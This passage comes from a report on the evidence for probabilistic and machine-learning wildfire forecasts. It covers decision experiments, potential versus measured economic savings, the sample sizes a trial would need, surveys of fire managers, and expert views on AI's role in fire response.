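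Other research supports the general benefit of uncertainty forecasts for decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) report that they improve weather-related decisions and reduce the effects of forecast error. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, adds that the benefit does not depend on higher education. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review, concludes that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well.

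In LeClerc's experiment, the experimenter made the probabilities match the simulated frequencies, a guarantee that users of fire networks lack. The experiment also compared showing people a single temperature with showing them a probability. It did not test whether people decide better when they also see how far the ensemble members disagree about that probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* urges designers to ask whether people would benefit from that extra information. The laboratory evidence therefore supports giving fire services probabilities, but it is little help in judging whether to give them maps of epistemic uncertainty.

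### Calculated savings

Studies of hazard forecasts usually calculate the money a forecast could save rather than measure what it did save. Ardid, Power and colleagues (2026), in *From forecast skill to economic value*, trained machine-learning models on weather-station data from the Sunshine Coast, Brisbane and Hobart in Australia, updating the forecasts more than once an hour. They found that the models had 10% to 30% more skill than the Fire Behaviour Index, a fire danger rating, and twice the potential savings.

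These are potential savings, calculated for a user who picks the best threshold and always acts on it, so they do not show that a fire service saved money. The size of the gain is also unclear without the starting point, since relative economic value could have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

Ardid and colleagues also found that performance became stable after about 30 fire events, which is encouraging for regions with few records. But an estimate of overall fire frequency from 30 events has a standard error of about 18%, even if the fires are independent. After 30 fires, a model could rank days well by fire risk and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

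Frisvold, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Information Source and User Attributes Affect Use of Fire Management Information* that earlier estimates of the benefits of fire information considered hypothetical or potential use. These estimates therefore do not measure the value of actual improvements in decisions. The few studies of actual use mostly concern farming.

A trial could measure real savings, but only large ones. In the district example, the average expense per district-day is €1,200 without a useful forecast and €560 with the better forecaster. If a service randomly assigned district-days to the two approaches, it would need about 1,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an ensemble saved 5% more than a single network, or €28 per district-day, the service would need roughly 290,000 district-days in each group for the same chance of detecting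 it. With 100 districts and a 120-day fire season, that would take about 48 years.

Researchers need far fewer days if they compare both forecasts on the same past days, because the only days that count are those on which the forecasts recommend different actions. But they then have to assume how much damage a crew would have prevented, as Ardid and colleagues do when they calculate potential value. A service could measure this separately by recording how quickly crews contain fires when they are on standby and when they are not.

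### What agencies use and ask for

The forecast also has to reach someone who will use it. Frisvold and colleagues surveyed fire managers in the south-western United States in autumn 2021 and analysed answers from 175 of them about 33 sources of information. Managers were more likely to use general weather and climate websites than fire decision support tools, which are software that helps with choices such as where to send crews. They were most likely to use other sources made for fire management.

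In Frisvold and colleagues' survey, a manager's agency, role and dispatch centre helped predict which sources they used, while age, education and experience added almost nothing. This suggests that developers may achieve more by adding probabilities to the products dispatch centres already use than by training individual managers to read a new uncertainty map. The survey predates most of the fire networks in this report, so it does not show how managers would respond to them. It also does not establish why managers don't use decision support tools more.

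LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm track did not help and that "we need less data and more decision-level information." An expected number of fires with a range, or a list of districts above the service's own threshold, would come closer to that request than an ensemble of maps. LeClerc's results suggest keeping the probability alongside any recommendation, since participants who got advice without a probability did no better than those who got only a temperature.

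Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, is also cautious about what AI will add. In an interview for *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), he said that research that recommends how to divide crews between several fires has potential, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree." He wants people to keep making the decisions about risk, partly because a model may have no data showing that residents at the end of a road have no cars.

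*A promising future for fire weather forecasting using AI* (Barosh, 2025) describes a neural network by Ryan Lagerquist, a researcher at CIRA, a Colorado State University institute. The network produces an ensemble of forecasts for seven measures of fire weather up to 14 days ahead. It beat the physics-based forecasts it corrects on almost all 98 combinations of measure and lead time. Lagerquist hopes that forecasters and firefighters will look at the best and worst cases and apply their own tolerance for risk.

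The evidence for this network is its forecast error, and Barosh reports no test of whether users make better choices with the ensemble. The article's main example is the Marshall Fire, which struck Colorado in December 2021. Two days ahead, the worst-case and median maps both showed the most extreme category of fire weather at the fire's location, so someone who saw only the median would have had the same warning there.
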